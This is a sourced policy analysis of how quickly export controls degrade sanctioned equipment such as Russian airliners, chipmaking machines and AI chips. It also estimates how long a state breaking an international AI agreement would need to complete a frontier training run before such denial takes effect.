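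The formula counts machines, but their total output can fall faster or slower than their number. A data centre can run its chips more slowly to reduce wear, which lowers output before any chip fails. An airline can sell more of the seats on its remaining aircraft, so passenger numbers hold up while the fleet shrinks.

### Russia's Western-built airliners

Russian airlines responded to the 2022 sanctions by keeping the foreign aircraft they had leased. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) counted 1,287 airliners in Russia in April 2022. Of these, 817 were foreign-made, and they carried 95% of passenger traffic.

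Russian airlines began stripping aircraft for parts within months of the 2022 sanctions. By August 2022, at least 50 of Aeroflot's 360 airliners hadn't flown since July (The Moscow Times, 2022). Many foreign routes had closed, so Aeroflot had idle aircraft to take parts from. Russia's aviation authority permitted the practice at the end of that year, according to Oliver Wyman's *Ukraine Sanctions Stifle Russia’s Commercial Aviation*. In 2025, Aeroflot agreed to a deal worth about $130 million to take over eight Boeing freighters just to dismantle them (Espreso, 2025).

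By October 2025, Russian airlines had 1,135 aircraft, of which 1,088 were airworthy. Euromaidan Press' *Russia set to lose nearly 30% of its aircraft by 2030* (2025) relays a Ukrainian intelligence claim that airlines had stripped the other 47 for parts, though some may have been waiting for repairs. About 67% of the fleet, or about 760 aircraft, was foreign-made, according to Ukrinform's *Russia returns old aircraft to service due to air fleet shortage*. That is 7% fewer than in April 2022, a loss of about 2% a year. The 760 include a few old jets that airlines had brought back from storage.

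The latest detailed count comes from the newspaper Kommersant, which examined Russia's 11 largest airlines in June 2026. The figures below are from Meduza's *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer* (2026). The subtotals add up to two aircraft fewer than the total.

| Airline | Aircraft | Not flying | Share not flying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aeroflot group | 349 | 37 | 11% |
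| S7 | 104 | 33 | 32% |
| Other large airlines | 218 | 60 | 28% |
| All 11 | 673 | 130 | 19% |

Experts told Kommersant that it is normal for about 10% of aircraft to be unable to fly. If that was true of these airlines before the invasion, the share able to fly has fallen from about 90% to 81% in 52 months, or by 2.5% a year. Adding the 2% a year that left the fleet gives the 4–5% at the start of this section. These airlines could still smuggle parts and strip other aircraft for them, so a complete cutoff would presumably have caused faster losses.

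### Which aircraft failed first

The newest aircraft have had the most trouble. In January 2025, 31 of S7's 39 Airbus A320neo and A321neo jets were idle, according to The Moscow Times (2025). But Aeroflot's budget airline Pobeda was flying all 42 of its Boeing 737s in the summer of 2026. The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026) finds the same pattern at other airlines with many newer Western jets. Older models probably have more independent repair shops and more scrapped aircraft to supply parts.

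S7's trouble had other causes besides sanctions. The newest generation of engines has been unreliable everywhere. According to IATA, the airlines' trade association, 648 aircraft with Pratt & Whitney's geared turbofan engines were out of service worldwide in March 2025, or 28% of that fleet. At S7, the share out of service in January was almost 80%. S7 also planned to bring back about half of its idle jets for the summer, so it may have been saving their engines for the busiest months.

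Small fleets have suffered too, perhaps because they have few aircraft to strip for parts. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reported in February 2026 that fewer than 60 of Russia's 93 foreign long-haul jets were operational. The airline Severny Veter was flying only two of its nine.

### More breakdowns, but no clear rise in crashes

Equipment faults on Russian airliners caused more than 800 cancelled flights and emergency landings from January to late November 2025, up from just over 200 in the same period of 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (2025). The count relies on a single online channel that tracks incidents, so better reporting could explain part of the increase.

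Deaths and destroyed aircraft show no such jump. The Moscow Times' *Is Flying in Russia as Deadly as it Seems?* cites data from JACDEC, a German air safety company, showing that deaths have stayed near their ten-year average of about 30 a year. The Interstate Aviation Committee's *The IAC Chairman took part in the meeting of the Public Council* reports that 2025 had fewer accidents than any other year in the past decade except 2019. The committee investigates accidents for Russia and several neighbours, and its account of a meeting with Russian officials isn't an independent source. But both findings are consistent with airlines and inspectors usually grounding faulty aircraft before they crash. United24 Media reports that regulators suspended more than 480 aircraft for defects at some point between 2023 and 2025, and found that some airlines had falsely reported maintenance as complete.

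### When passenger numbers fell

Russian airlines carried 108.9 million passengers in 2025, 2.5% fewer than in 2024, according to Interfax's *Russian airlines see overall passenger traffic fall 2.5%* (2026). Aviation Week's *Russia's Air Passenger Traffic Falls For First Time Since 2022* reports that this was the first yearly fall since 2022. If the aircraft shortage caused it, the shortage first reduced passenger numbers 34 to 46 months after the controls took effect. The decline then steepened, to 5.6% in the first ten months of 2026 and 10.5% in October alone, according to ПРАЙМ's *Пассажиропоток российских авиакомпаний в январе-октябре снизился на 5,6%* (2026).

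The cause of the fall in passenger numbers is disputed. Russia's airline association mostly blames the shortage of aircraft (Goble, 2026, *Russian Airlines Carried Nearly Four Percent Fewer Passengers Domestically in 2025*). A transport official quoted by Interfax (2026) instead blamed closed airports in the south and temporary airspace restrictions, which Russia imposes because of the war. Aircraft were 89.5% full in 2025, which makes weak demand an unlikely explanation but fits either of the other two, since both a shortage of aircraft and closed airports would reduce the number of seats available.

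In October 2026 the Aeroflot group, with a normal share of its fleet out of service, carried 5.5% fewer passengers than a year earlier, according to Kommersant's *«Аэрофлот» сократил перевозки в октябре* (2026). By subtraction, the other airlines carried about 16% fewer. Airport closures affected both, so the difference is weak evidence that missing aircraft contributed to the decline, though the other airlines may use the affected airports more.

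Russia has also turned to foreign airlines to make up for its missing aircraft. They carried 24.3 million passengers to and from Russia in 2025, up 21%, according to www1.ru's *Has the Russian aircraft fleet exhausted itself?* (2026). In October 2026 Moscow asked Vietnam for aircraft complete with crews and maintenance, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026). These would be Boeings or Airbuses, so the deal could expose Vietnamese airlines to secondary sanctions.

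Predictions of a sudden collapse have been wrong so far. In October 2025 Ukrainian intelligence said Russia's airline fleet might shrink by more than half by 2026, but four-fifths of the large airlines' aircraft were flying in the summer of 2026. The consultancy Oliver Wyman came much closer with its 2023 forecast that the fleet would be 25% smaller in 2033 than in January 2022, a decline of 2.6% a year. The decline may still speed up. Sergei Chemezov, head of the state company Rostec, said in 2025 that airlines would have to retire at least 200 of about 700 Boeing and Airbus jets by 2030 (The Moscow Times, 2025). That would be almost 7% a year.

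### Iran after four decades

Iran has had trouble buying American aircraft and parts since its 1979 revolution. Its airlines survived by buying used jets through intermediaries, stripping old ones for parts and learning to do their own repairs. After the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran ordered about 200 new aircraft from Airbus and Boeing, but only three Airbus jets had arrived when the United States left the deal in 2018. In 2021 the Association of Iranian Airlines said that more than half of the country's airliners were out of service for lack of parts, especially engines.

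Iran's fleet can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because Iran kept adding used aircraft, but it does show that a country can keep a smaller, older fleet flying for more than 40 years. Iran now repairs landing gear for Russian airlines, according to United24 Media. A sanctioned country that learns to maintain foreign machines can pass on the skill, so a later cutoff of another country may take longer to work.

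### Chipmaking machines

A chip factory relies on its suppliers far more continuously than an airline does. ASML's engineers install the factory's lithography machines, align the optics, replace worn laser parts and update the software. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research do similar work on the machines that deposit and etch thin layers of material. Normal use wears away the inside of an etching machine, so factories routinely replace some of its parts. A machine can also become useless without breaking down if it drifts so far out of adjustment that too few of the chips work.

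The October 2022 rule stopped Americans from servicing equipment at advanced Chinese factories. Within days, Lam and the American inspection-machine maker KLA withdrew staff from the memory maker YMTC, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. ASML's other employees could continue. The Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines in September 2023 and for two older models a year later.

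Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that the Dutch government would probably let some of ASML's licences to service and supply spare parts for machines in China lapse at the end of that year, and that some machines could stop working as early as 2025. But allied companies were evidently still servicing machines in China in April 2026, when American senators introduced the MATCH Act partly to stop it.

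The forecast of quick failure has therefore never been properly tested. YMTC lost its American engineers in 2022 but was selling a more advanced memory chip by early 2025, and SMIC's advanced capacity kept growing. Chinese factories have also learned to work without official help. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that they were upgrading older ASML machines with secondhand parts.

Some of the American machines may have run at lower yields or needed more downtime after the engineers left, but the factories don't publish those figures. Losing only some of the servicing does not seem to have stopped production in three years. If ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American companies withdrew together, the most demanding machines could start to fail within months, though a factory with a large stock of parts would last longer.

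### AI chips

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has the best-known failure data, covering 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips. Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. The yearly rates below are based on the chips' combined running time of 2,424 years.

| Cause | Interruptions | Yearly rate per 100 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
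| Faulty GPU | 148 | 6.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory in the GPU | 72 | 3.0 |
| Other GPU faults | 48 | 2.0 |
| Software bugs | 54 | 2.2 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 1.4 |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 1.3 |
| Everything else | 30 | 1.2 |
| Total | 419 | 17.3 |

Most of these interruptions delayed Meta's training without the loss of a chip. An operator can recover from a software bug by restarting from the last saved copy of the model, and can fix a broken cable by replacing it. Only three of the 419 interruptions needed significant manual work, and the cluster spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

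Even a "faulty GPU" may work again after a reset or a repair. The 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs and their memory work out to about 9% of the chips a year, which is a reasonable upper estimate of permanent losses in this cluster. If a third of those chips were beyond repair (an assumption, since Meta doesn't give the number), the rate would be 3%. Both figures are based on less than two months of operation early in the chips' lives, when manufacturing defects tend to appear, so they are a poor guide to wear after several years.

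*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis et al., 2024), a later study from Meta, covers 11 months on two clusters of older A100 chips. It found 6.5 failures per thousand server-days on one cluster and 2.3 on the other. With eight chips in each server, that is about 30 and 11 failures per 100 chips a year. These figures include faults that technicians could fix, so they don't give a rate of permanent loss. The nearly threefold difference between two clusters run by the same company is also a good reason to distrust any single figure.

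Judging by companies' accounts, servers have a useful life of five or six years. In 2025 Meta depreciated its servers over five and a half years, and Amazon cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was advancing so quickly. These periods depend on when a newer chip would make better use of the electricity, as well as on when the old one breaks. Microsoft rented out Nvidia's K80 chips from 2016 to 2023, so a chip can keep working for almost seven years. A state that couldn't buy replacements would have a strong reason to keep its chips that long.

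China has some experience of maintaining AI chips without the manufacturer's help, because Nvidia doesn't service smuggled ones. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen repaired them, and that one handled up to 500 a month. If 9% of chips fail each year, a company handling 500 a month could keep up with the failures in a cluster of about 65,000 chips, provided it could repair them all. Some repairs would still require parts from other chips or smuggled memory.

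### Which would fail first?

Without spare parts and servicing, chipmaking machines would probably fail fastest, followed by AI chips and then airliners. The table gives estimates of how long each would take to lose 5% of its output.

| Equipment | Time to lose 5% of output | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chipmaking machines | Perhaps months | Forecasts of a complete cutoff that hasn't happened |
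| AI chips | 7 to 20 months | Failure rates of 9% and 3%, with no spares or repairs |
| Airliners | About 4 years | Russian passenger numbers, which other causes also reduced |

Only the airliner figure comes from a country that was actually cut off from official parts and servicing, and even there it's unclear how much of the fall was due to the aircraft. The order of AI chips and airliners is uncertain because the table compares chips that get no repairs with airliners that had smuggled and stripped parts. With a 5% reserve of spare chips and a few competent repair shops, a data centre might last as long as Russia's airlines have. Chipmaking machines more clearly belong in first place because they need regular attention even when nothing has broken, but their failure would reduce the supply of new chips without stopping those already in data centres.

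## How long would a violator need to finish a training run on chips it already holds?

A state with 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. A run ten times as large, probably close to the biggest of 2026, would take almost ten months on the same chips, or one month on a million H100-equivalents. A violator would also need time to prepare the run and refine the model afterwards, and some would first have to find chips or somewhere to put them. With these steps included, breakout time is probably two to eight months for a leading state and longer for others.

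### The training-time formula

The length of a training run depends on its size and on how much arithmetic the chips do each second:

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 10^15. Utilisation is the share of that speed a run achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. With 100,000 H100-equivalents and 40% utilisation:

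100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

4 × 10^19 × 86,400 seconds = 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP per day

10^26 / (3.5 × 10^24) = 29 days

The table gives the same calculation for other stocks of chips and sizes of run.

| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
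| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Developers use a rearranged version of the formula to report training compute under the EU's AI Act. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two AI models, applies it to a 15-minute trial on eight Nvidia B200 chips: 8 chips × 900 seconds × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.30 = 4.9 × 10^18 FLOP.

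Utilisation is the hardest input to know in advance. *Thomson* measured 56% and 85% in two stages of training a small model, well above its conservative assumption of 30%. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another small model, gives 250,000 A100 chip-hours for 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 20% of the chips' theoretical speed. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together took about 2.9 million chip-hours and an estimated 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 38% utilisation if each chip's theoretical speed is taken as 10^15 FLOP per second. So 40% is reasonable for a skilled team, but an inexperienced one might need twice the time shown in the table.

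Adding chips also tends to lower utilisation, because each chip spends more time exchanging data with others. A million chips may therefore be less than ten times as fast as 100,000. But a violator could train up to twice as fast by using less precise 8-bit arithmetic.

### Chips that fail during the run

Suppose 10% of the chips fail each year and the violator replaces none. In the last section's formula for a shrinking fleet, *a* is then 0.105, because e^(−0.105) = 0.9. The chips' combined work after T years equals what the full fleet would do in (1 − e^(−aT)) / a years. For a run that would otherwise take 290 days:

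(1 − e^(−0.105T)) / 0.105 = 290 / 365

T = −ln(1 − 0.105 × 290 / 365) / 0.105 = 0.83 years, or about 303 days

Attrition adds 13 days to this run, and only about three hours to a 29-day run.

### How large and how long are frontier runs?

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI's previous model, Grok 3, was the first above 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. These are estimates, because developers rarely publish how much compute they used.

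An informal online analysis, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, estimates that the main training runs behind the best models of late 2025 used 10 to 25 times as much compute as GPT-4's, or about 2–5 × 10^26 FLOP. The training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would use well over 10^27 FLOP, so the 10^27 in these examples may be several times too low. A run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would take a million H100-equivalents 145 days.

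A strong model can need much less compute. CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be only about eight months behind the best American models. It has 49 billion active parameters (the part of the model used on each token, or piece of text), according to NVIDIA, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports that it was trained on 33 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals 6 × active parameters × tokens. That gives about 10^25 FLOP, which 10,000 H100-equivalents could do in a month.

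Frontier runs have also become longer, by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, as Epoch AI found from 38 models. It calculates that runs longer than about nine months waste money, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and methods and still finish at the same time. A simple version of the calculation takes a run of T years that has to end on a fixed date. Its value is proportional to:

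T × e^(−gT)

Here *g* is the rate at which chips and methods improve. The expression is largest when T = 1/g. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips by 1.35 times, *g* is ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.4, and the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI expected frontier runs to reach that length around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from 2025 to 2029. The May 2027 estimate implies that runs last about seven months at the end of 2026.

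This limit would be weaker for a violator. A state that can't buy better chips gains nothing by waiting for them, and if an agreement has also stopped research, waiting won't bring better algorithms either. Such a state would have an economic reason to accept a training run of a year or more, although a longer run gives other states more time to respond.

### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. Epoch AI estimates that the FLOP needed falls by a factor of three each year, with a range of two to six. The table starts with a 10^27 FLOP run on 100,000 H100-equivalents and compares Epoch's rate with slower progress under an agreement that restricts research.

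| Years later | FLOP needed, at 3 times a year | Length of run | Length of run, at 1.5 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^27 | 290 days | 290 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 96 days | 193 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 32 days | 129 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 11 days | 86 days |

After two years at the faster rate, a run of about 10^26 FLOP could produce a model as capable as a 10^27 run could at the start. A stock of chips that was too small to matter when governments signed the agreement could then be enough for a violation. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research into more efficient training as well as large runs. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency, and cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of ordinary progress.

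### Who holds the chips?

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Five American companies owned 71% of them, according to Epoch AI. The figures below are all estimates for about that date.

| Holder | H100-equivalents | Likely range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google, chips owned | 5 million | Not given |
| OpenAI, chips used | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind, chips used | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
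| Anthropic, chips used | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| China, bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| China, smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| China, made at home | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| China, rented abroad | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.8 million |

Google's total comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and the figures for chips that AI developers use come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The Chinese figures come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which gives a total of 2.8 million.

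A Chinese government that broke an agreement couldn't count on the rented chips, since their owners could switch them off. That leaves about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. Huawei's expected output in 2026 would raise this to about 2.7 million, not counting any imported H200s. In principle, 1.8 million could finish a 10^27 FLOP run in 16 days. But they are spread over many sites and come in many incompatible types, and most are busy serving customers.

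The size of the largest sites is probably a better guide, because training works best on chips with fast links between them. The times below assume 40% utilisation everywhere.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,112,000 | 3 days | 26 days |
| VNET Ulanqab, China | 123,000 | 24 days | 235 days |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 | 36 days | 357 days |

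Epoch AI estimates these totals from satellite images and other evidence in *Colossus 2* (2026), *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) and *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Both Chinese sites seem to use Huawei's Ascend processors, which are harder to train on than Nvidia's chips, so their actual training times would probably be longer. But the gap could narrow quickly, since Epoch AI projects that Ulanqab will have 388,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2027, enough for a 10^27 run in 75 days.

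Figures for smaller states are much rougher. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites estimates that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%. All other countries together would then have about 3 million H100-equivalents. The AI Diffusion Rule, which Washington never enforced, would have limited most countries to importing about 50,000 H100s each between 2025 and 2027, according to *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (Rhodium Group, 2025). That many chips could finish a 10^26 run in 58 days and a 10^27 run in 19 months.

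These totals go out of date quickly. The computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### What a violator would hold under an agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets countries keep their chips, so a member that broke it would start with almost all the chips it owned before the agreement. Until the violation, inspectors would check that its larger clusters were only running existing models or doing approved training.

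A violator could exceed the draft's training limits with little warning. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, it would pass the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP after seven hours. The draft sets a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement, which the same cluster would pass in 42 minutes. Further training may be the more worrying route if the violator is a leading state, because it could improve a model it already has instead of starting again.

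The limit on unmonitored chips is much harder to get around. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The draft also counts chips linked by fast connections as one cluster, and caps their total memory, to stop anyone from joining many small clusters together.

A violator would be better prepared under a looser agreement than under a ban like that of Scher and colleagues. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a registry of advanced chips, with random audits, and would let only states that accept international safeguards import the chips. Frontier training runs could continue under supervision, so a state that left the system would have experienced teams and perhaps a run already under way. After years under a ban, its researchers would be out of practice.

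### Declared and undeclared chips

A state could break the agreement using chips it had declared or chips it had kept hidden. Declared chips are already installed, powered and connected, and there may be a million of them. A state using them could start almost at once, but inspectors would soon notice.

An undeclared stock would be smaller, and its owner would have to keep its purchases, buildings and electricity use secret. Judging by Colossus 2, recent Nvidia chips with the computing power of 100,000 H100s need about 85 megawatts for the computers alone. The same computing power takes 180 to 210 megawatts at the two Chinese sites, so a state that relied on Huawei's current chips would have more electricity use to hide.

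A stock of chips that is small by national standards could still be large enough for a dangerous training run. If inspectors found 95% of the computing power now inside China, the 5% they missed would be 90,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 32 days.

It would be difficult to count accurately the chips a violator already holds. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The gap between the low and high ends of that range is more computing power than the Colossus 2 data centre has. Many of these chips probably went to separate buyers in small lots, since one seller described typical orders of 200 to 300. A government would have to gather them in one place before it could use them for a large run.

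### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only the final training run. Developers first test their methods on smaller models, because a mistake in a run that lasts months is very expensive. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up less than half of research computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. On that evidence, a complete project needs more than twice the FLOP of its final run.

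A violator that copied a known method might need fewer experiments. MiniMax, which follows the American leaders, spent a larger share of its computing on final runs than OpenAI, but Z.ai, also a follower, did not. Three companies are too few to settle the question. A violator could also run some of its experiments before anyone had reason to respond, since the draft agreement requires no approval for runs below 10^22 FLOP. It would need a large collection of training data, which a state with leading AI companies already has.

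Developers train the model further after the main run, including through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The informal analysis of late-2025 models suggests that this stage now uses about as much computing as the main run. If so, a main run that takes 29 days by the formula would mean about 58 days of training in total.

The later stages can also take a long time without using many chips. The main run of *EngGPT2* lasted about 23 days on up to 512 chips. The stages after it took another 18 days but used only 7% of the total chip-hours. The team used far fewer chips for most of that work, so it could probably have finished sooner with more, but ten times as many chips wouldn't make these stages ten times as fast.

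Experiments, training and refinement usually take 6 to 18 months. A violator in a hurry could need much less, particularly if it had prepared in advance, and it could skip the testing before release.

### Moving chips and building a site

A violator whose chips aren't yet in a working data centre has to house them first. The four-month record that Finke cites is for xAI's Colossus 1, which took 122 days to build, according to OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter in the World*. Epoch AI estimates that it had about 100,000 H100-equivalents when it opened in September 2024.

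Most builders are slower than xAI. Its Colossus 2 site took six months to reach 200 megawatts, while comparable sites for Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15 months, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years for a full gigawatt. DeepSeek's planned gigawatt site in Inner Mongolia had been reported by summer 2026 but may not start partial operations until late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

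Two hundred megawatts would be enough to power 100,000 H100-equivalents of almost any recent chip, so a violator wouldn't need a gigawatt. Starting with an empty building would save some time, but the violator would still have to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. Epoch AI assumes this takes about 150 days from a finished roof to first operation.

### Breakout times for three kinds of violator

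The estimates below use the formula at 40% utilisation and add one to six months for preparation and later training. This range is a judgement, with the low end assuming a team that prepared in advance and follows a known method, and the high end allowing time for experiments and a long stage of reinforcement learning.

| Violator | H100-equivalents | Size of main run | Getting and installing chips | Main run | Breakout time |
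| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading state using declared chips | 500,000 to 1 million | 10^27 FLOP | None | 1–2 months | 2–8 months |
| State with a small hidden stock | 10,000 to 50,000 | 10^26 FLOP | None | 2–10 months | 3–16 months |
| State that must still acquire chips | 100,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 6–12 months | 1 month | 8–19 months, or far longer |

The range for the leading state fits the United States best. China could match it only by linking several sites or waiting for larger ones, and a 10^27 FLOP run at Ulanqab alone would take almost eight months, not counting any other work. Either country might finish within weeks if it only wanted to improve a model it already had, because a million H100-equivalents can add 10^26 FLOP of training in three days.

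How long a run would take on a hidden stock of chips depends mostly on the size of the stock. The main run, of 10^26 FLOP, would take over nine months with 10,000 H100-equivalents and less than two with 50,000. A run that small is realistic only if algorithms have improved or the state accepts being behind the frontier. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 19 months even with 50,000 H100-equivalents.

The third violator is a country outside the agreement that has just obtained enough chips and is starting to build. Finke has this case in mind when recommending four months' notice before a state may leave an agreement. The lower figure of eight months assumes that somebody sells the country the chips. At the same unit cost as Colossus 2, 100,000 H100-equivalents and their data centre would cost about $3.2 billion, which many governments could afford. If the members of the agreement already restrict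 exports and track new chips, the purchase could take years or never succeed.

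## Would export denial take effect before the training run ends?

Export denial would almost certainly come too late to stop a leading state that breaks an AI agreement with a single training run on chips it already holds. Such a state could finish the run in two to eight months. Some past controls caused shortages that quickly, but only in industries that used up foreign parts every day. Denial has a much better chance of working against a state that still has to buy its chips, or one whose programme needs years of growing computing power.

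### The historical lags side by side

The table shows the number of months until supply or output first fell short. If the first rule left the main source of supply open, the binding rule is the later one that closed it. This was the May 2020 rule for Huawei and the October 2023 rule for Chinese AI developers. The table measures recovery time from the date of the binding rule.

| Case | Goods denied | Lag from first announcement | Lag from binding rule | Recovery |
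| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian carmakers | Car parts | A few weeks longer than from the rule | Under 2 months | Not within 22 months |
| Russian weapons industry | Chips and machine tools | A few weeks longer than from the rule | Under 2 months | 6–10 months |
| Huawei's phones | Processors made in Taiwan | 17–19 months | 5–7 months | 68–73 months |
| Chinese AI developers | AI chips | 21 months | 9 months | Not yet |
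| Huawei's AI chips | High-bandwidth memory | 1–13 months | Up to 12 months | Not yet |
| SMIC | American chipmaking tools | 15–26 months | 15–26 months | Not yet |
| Russian airlines | Aircraft, parts and servicing | 34–46 months | 34–46 months | Not yet |
| SMIC | The most advanced lithography machines | 54–66 months | 54–66 months | Not yet |

The lag between the binding rule and the damage was under eight months for Russia's factories and Huawei's phones, which used up foreign parts every day. Huawei's AI chips also need foreign parts, but a large stock of memory helped stretch their lag to as much as 12 months. SMIC and Russia's airlines could keep using the machines they had, and went more than a year before they ran short. Chinese AI developers reported a shortage after nine months because they wanted more chips, but the chips they already had kept working. A violator that needs no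 more chips would lose computing power only as its chips failed. At the failure rates in Meta's data, losing 5% of its computing power would take 7 to 20 months.

The 2022 export controls on Russia caused shortages quickly, partly because they were meant to. KSE Institute (2026) contrasts them with the 2014 controls, which mainly targeted the long-term development of Russia's oil and gas industry. But imports for the weapons industry recovered within a year, and missile output never visibly fell, so a quick shortage may do little lasting damage.

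A state planning a violation can stockpile from the day it signs the agreement, so lags measured from the first announcement are probably a better guide to how long it could hold out.

### Testing the three violators

Governments need time to notice a violation and decide what to do. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is designed to keep the decision short. An accused state would have five days to answer a request for clarification, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and rulings would have a target of hours or days. The agreement's Executive Council could then demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. This timetable would remove most of the diplomatic delay, but sanctions would still take time to have an effect once they were in force.

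| Violator | Breakout time | Detection and decision | Time left for denial | Delay to the main run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading state using declared chips | 2–8 months | About 1 month | 1–7 months | About 10 hours |
| State with a small hidden stock | 3–16 months | 4 months or more, perhaps never | Up to 12 months | 2 weeks at most |
| State that must still acquire chips | 8–19 months, or far longer | Ideally before the first delivery | Most of the breakout time | From nothing to a permanent stop |

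The estimate of a ten-hour delay for the leading state assumes a 58-day main run on 500,000 H100-equivalents, with 9% of the chips lost per year. The state could avoid even this delay by taking a few thousand chips from commercial services.

If the chips are hidden, the result depends on when other governments find them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power use of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so 10,000 to 50,000 of them would need 13 to 65 megawatts. Analysts could look for that much unexplained demand on the grid. But a state could generate the power itself, since even reactors that fit on an aircraft carrier can produce up to a few hundred megawatts. Spies, leaks and whistleblowers may be more likely than grid data to expose the site.

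Export denial would do little even if other governments discovered a 16-month project after four months. They would have a year left, which is longer than several of the lags in the first table, but failed chips would delay even the longest main run in this group, about 290 days on 10,000 chips, by only two weeks. Denial would hurt the violator more if it had planned to acquire more chips.

A state that must still acquire its chips is much more vulnerable, although the timing matters. Suppose it has ordered 100,000 H100-equivalents in equal monthly deliveries over six months, installs each delivery immediately, and wants to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

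| Deliveries stop | Chips received | Length of main run | Run ends, counted from the start of deliveries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On schedule, after 6 months | 100,000 | 29 days | Month 7 |
| After 3 months | 50,000 | 58 days | Month 5 |
| After 1 month | 16,700 | 174 days | Month 7 |
| Before the first delivery | 0 | No run | Never |

Cutting off deliveries after three months doubles the length of the run, but the state finishes earlier than planned because it starts training without waiting for the rest of its chips. Even a cutoff after one month barely changes the finish date. Only a cutoff before the first delivery reliably stops a run of this size. A larger run is easier to stop. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 19 months with the 50,000 chips delivered in three months, and almost five years with the 16,700 delivered in one month.

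This supports having export controls in place before anyone breaks the agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares them to the controls on ingredients for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It cites a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its performance on standard tests, and concludes that denying chips substantially limits what rogue actors can do. Even so, a small stock of chips isn't necessarily harmless, since DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000.

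### Gan's model of the response window

In Gan's model of a pause, a follower that secretly starts again advances through its own research, at a rate *a*, and by learning from the leader, which closes a share *δ* of the gap each month. If the gap in capability is *G* and the leader stands still, the gap shrinks each month by:

a + δG

Solving this for the time at which the gap reaches zero gives:

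catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

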